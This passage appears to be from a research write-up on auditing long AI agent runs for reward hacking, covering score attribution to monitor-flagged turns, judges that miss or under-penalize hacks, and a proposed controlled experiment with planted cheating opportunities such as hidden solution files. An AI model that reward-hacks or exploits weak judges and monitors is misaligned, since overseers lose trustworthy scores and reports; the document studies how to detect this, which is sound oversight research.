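Work by Beigi and colleagues supports part of this reply. If a reward model's hidden state distinguishes exploits from genuine responses but the model scores them alike, the score doesn't reflect information the model already has. An explanation that exposed this would show the developer that the reward model needs a different final calculation or different training, not just more context.

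However, a zero share is informative only if the auditor already suspects the turn. In a typical HackBench run, 263 of the 264 commands are legitimate, and most of them probably have little effect on any judge's score. A list of turns with zero shares would contain the hack along with a large part of the run, and nothing in it would distinguish the hack.

Reversing the order of the work solves this problem. A language model or a person first picks out suspicious turns without seeing the score, and the auditor then measures what share of the judge's score comes from those turns. A positive share means the judge rewards the hack, so training on its scores would probably encourage more hacking. A share of zero may mean the judge did not detect the hack. A negative share means the judge detected the hack but did not penalize it enough to outweigh the rest of the run.

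Testing only the turns that a monitor flags also requires far fewer scorings. If the monitor flags five turns, the auditor scores the full transcript and five shortened versions, each missing one flagged turn. Scoring each of these 50 times takes 300 scorings, compared with 13,250 for testing all 264 commands. The auditor should also try replacing each flagged turn with an honest alternative, which avoids some of the problems of deletion.

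Used this way, attribution doesn't catch the hack, because someone has already found it. It shows the developer how the judge responded to the hack, which is useful for repairing the judge and deciding which other scores to distrust.

### An experiment with human auditors

None of these studies compared people who audited transcripts with attributions to people who audited them without. It is therefore still unknown whether attributions help people audit long runs, but a controlled experiment could answer this.

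The experiment first needs a set of runs whose hacks are known for certain. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) offer a way to produce them in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They plant opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and software records when an agent takes one, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the transcript. However, the software flags any agent that opens the hidden file, even if it never uses the answer, and games are simpler than most professional work. The experiment would need longer coding and research tasks built the same way, with a judge to score the transcripts.

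Half of the runs should be honest, so that auditors can't succeed by flagging everything. The judge's score should depend on the hack in only half of the hacked runs. The researchers can check this beforehand by replacing each hack with honest work and rescoring the run many times. If the four-condition argument is right, attributions should help auditors when the score depended on the hack, and otherwise make little difference or even do harm.

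The researchers would then assign auditors at random to four groups:

| Group | What the auditors receive in addition to the transcript |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | Nothing |
| Attribution | The ten turns with the largest shares of the score |
| Random turns | Ten turns chosen at random but presented as if they were influential |
| Monitor | Ten turns that a language model considered suspicious |

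All auditors should have the same time limit. They should also get the same description of the task and of reward hacking, because the Petri experiments show how much such a description can matter. The group given random turns shows whether highlighting passages changes people's behavior regardless of which passages are highlighted. The researchers would measure how many hacks the auditors find, how often they flag honest runs, and whether they identify the right turn.

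The number of reviews depends on the size of the effect. Suppose auditors find 50 percent of the hacks without help and 65 percent with attributions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

reviews of hacked runs. With as many honest runs, that is 332 reviews per group and 1,328 in total. At an hour each, the auditors would need more than 1,300 hours. Testing the two kinds of hacked run separately would roughly double that, and the researchers would need still more reviews because those by the same person are not independent. A pilot with language models as auditors would take much less time, although people might respond differently to the same attributions.

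The most important comparison is between the attribution group and the monitor group. A language model can list ten suspicious turns after reading the transcript once, while reliable attributions can take thousands of scorings. Even if attributions help, an auditor would have little reason to use them for finding hacks unless they reveal some that the monitor's list misses.
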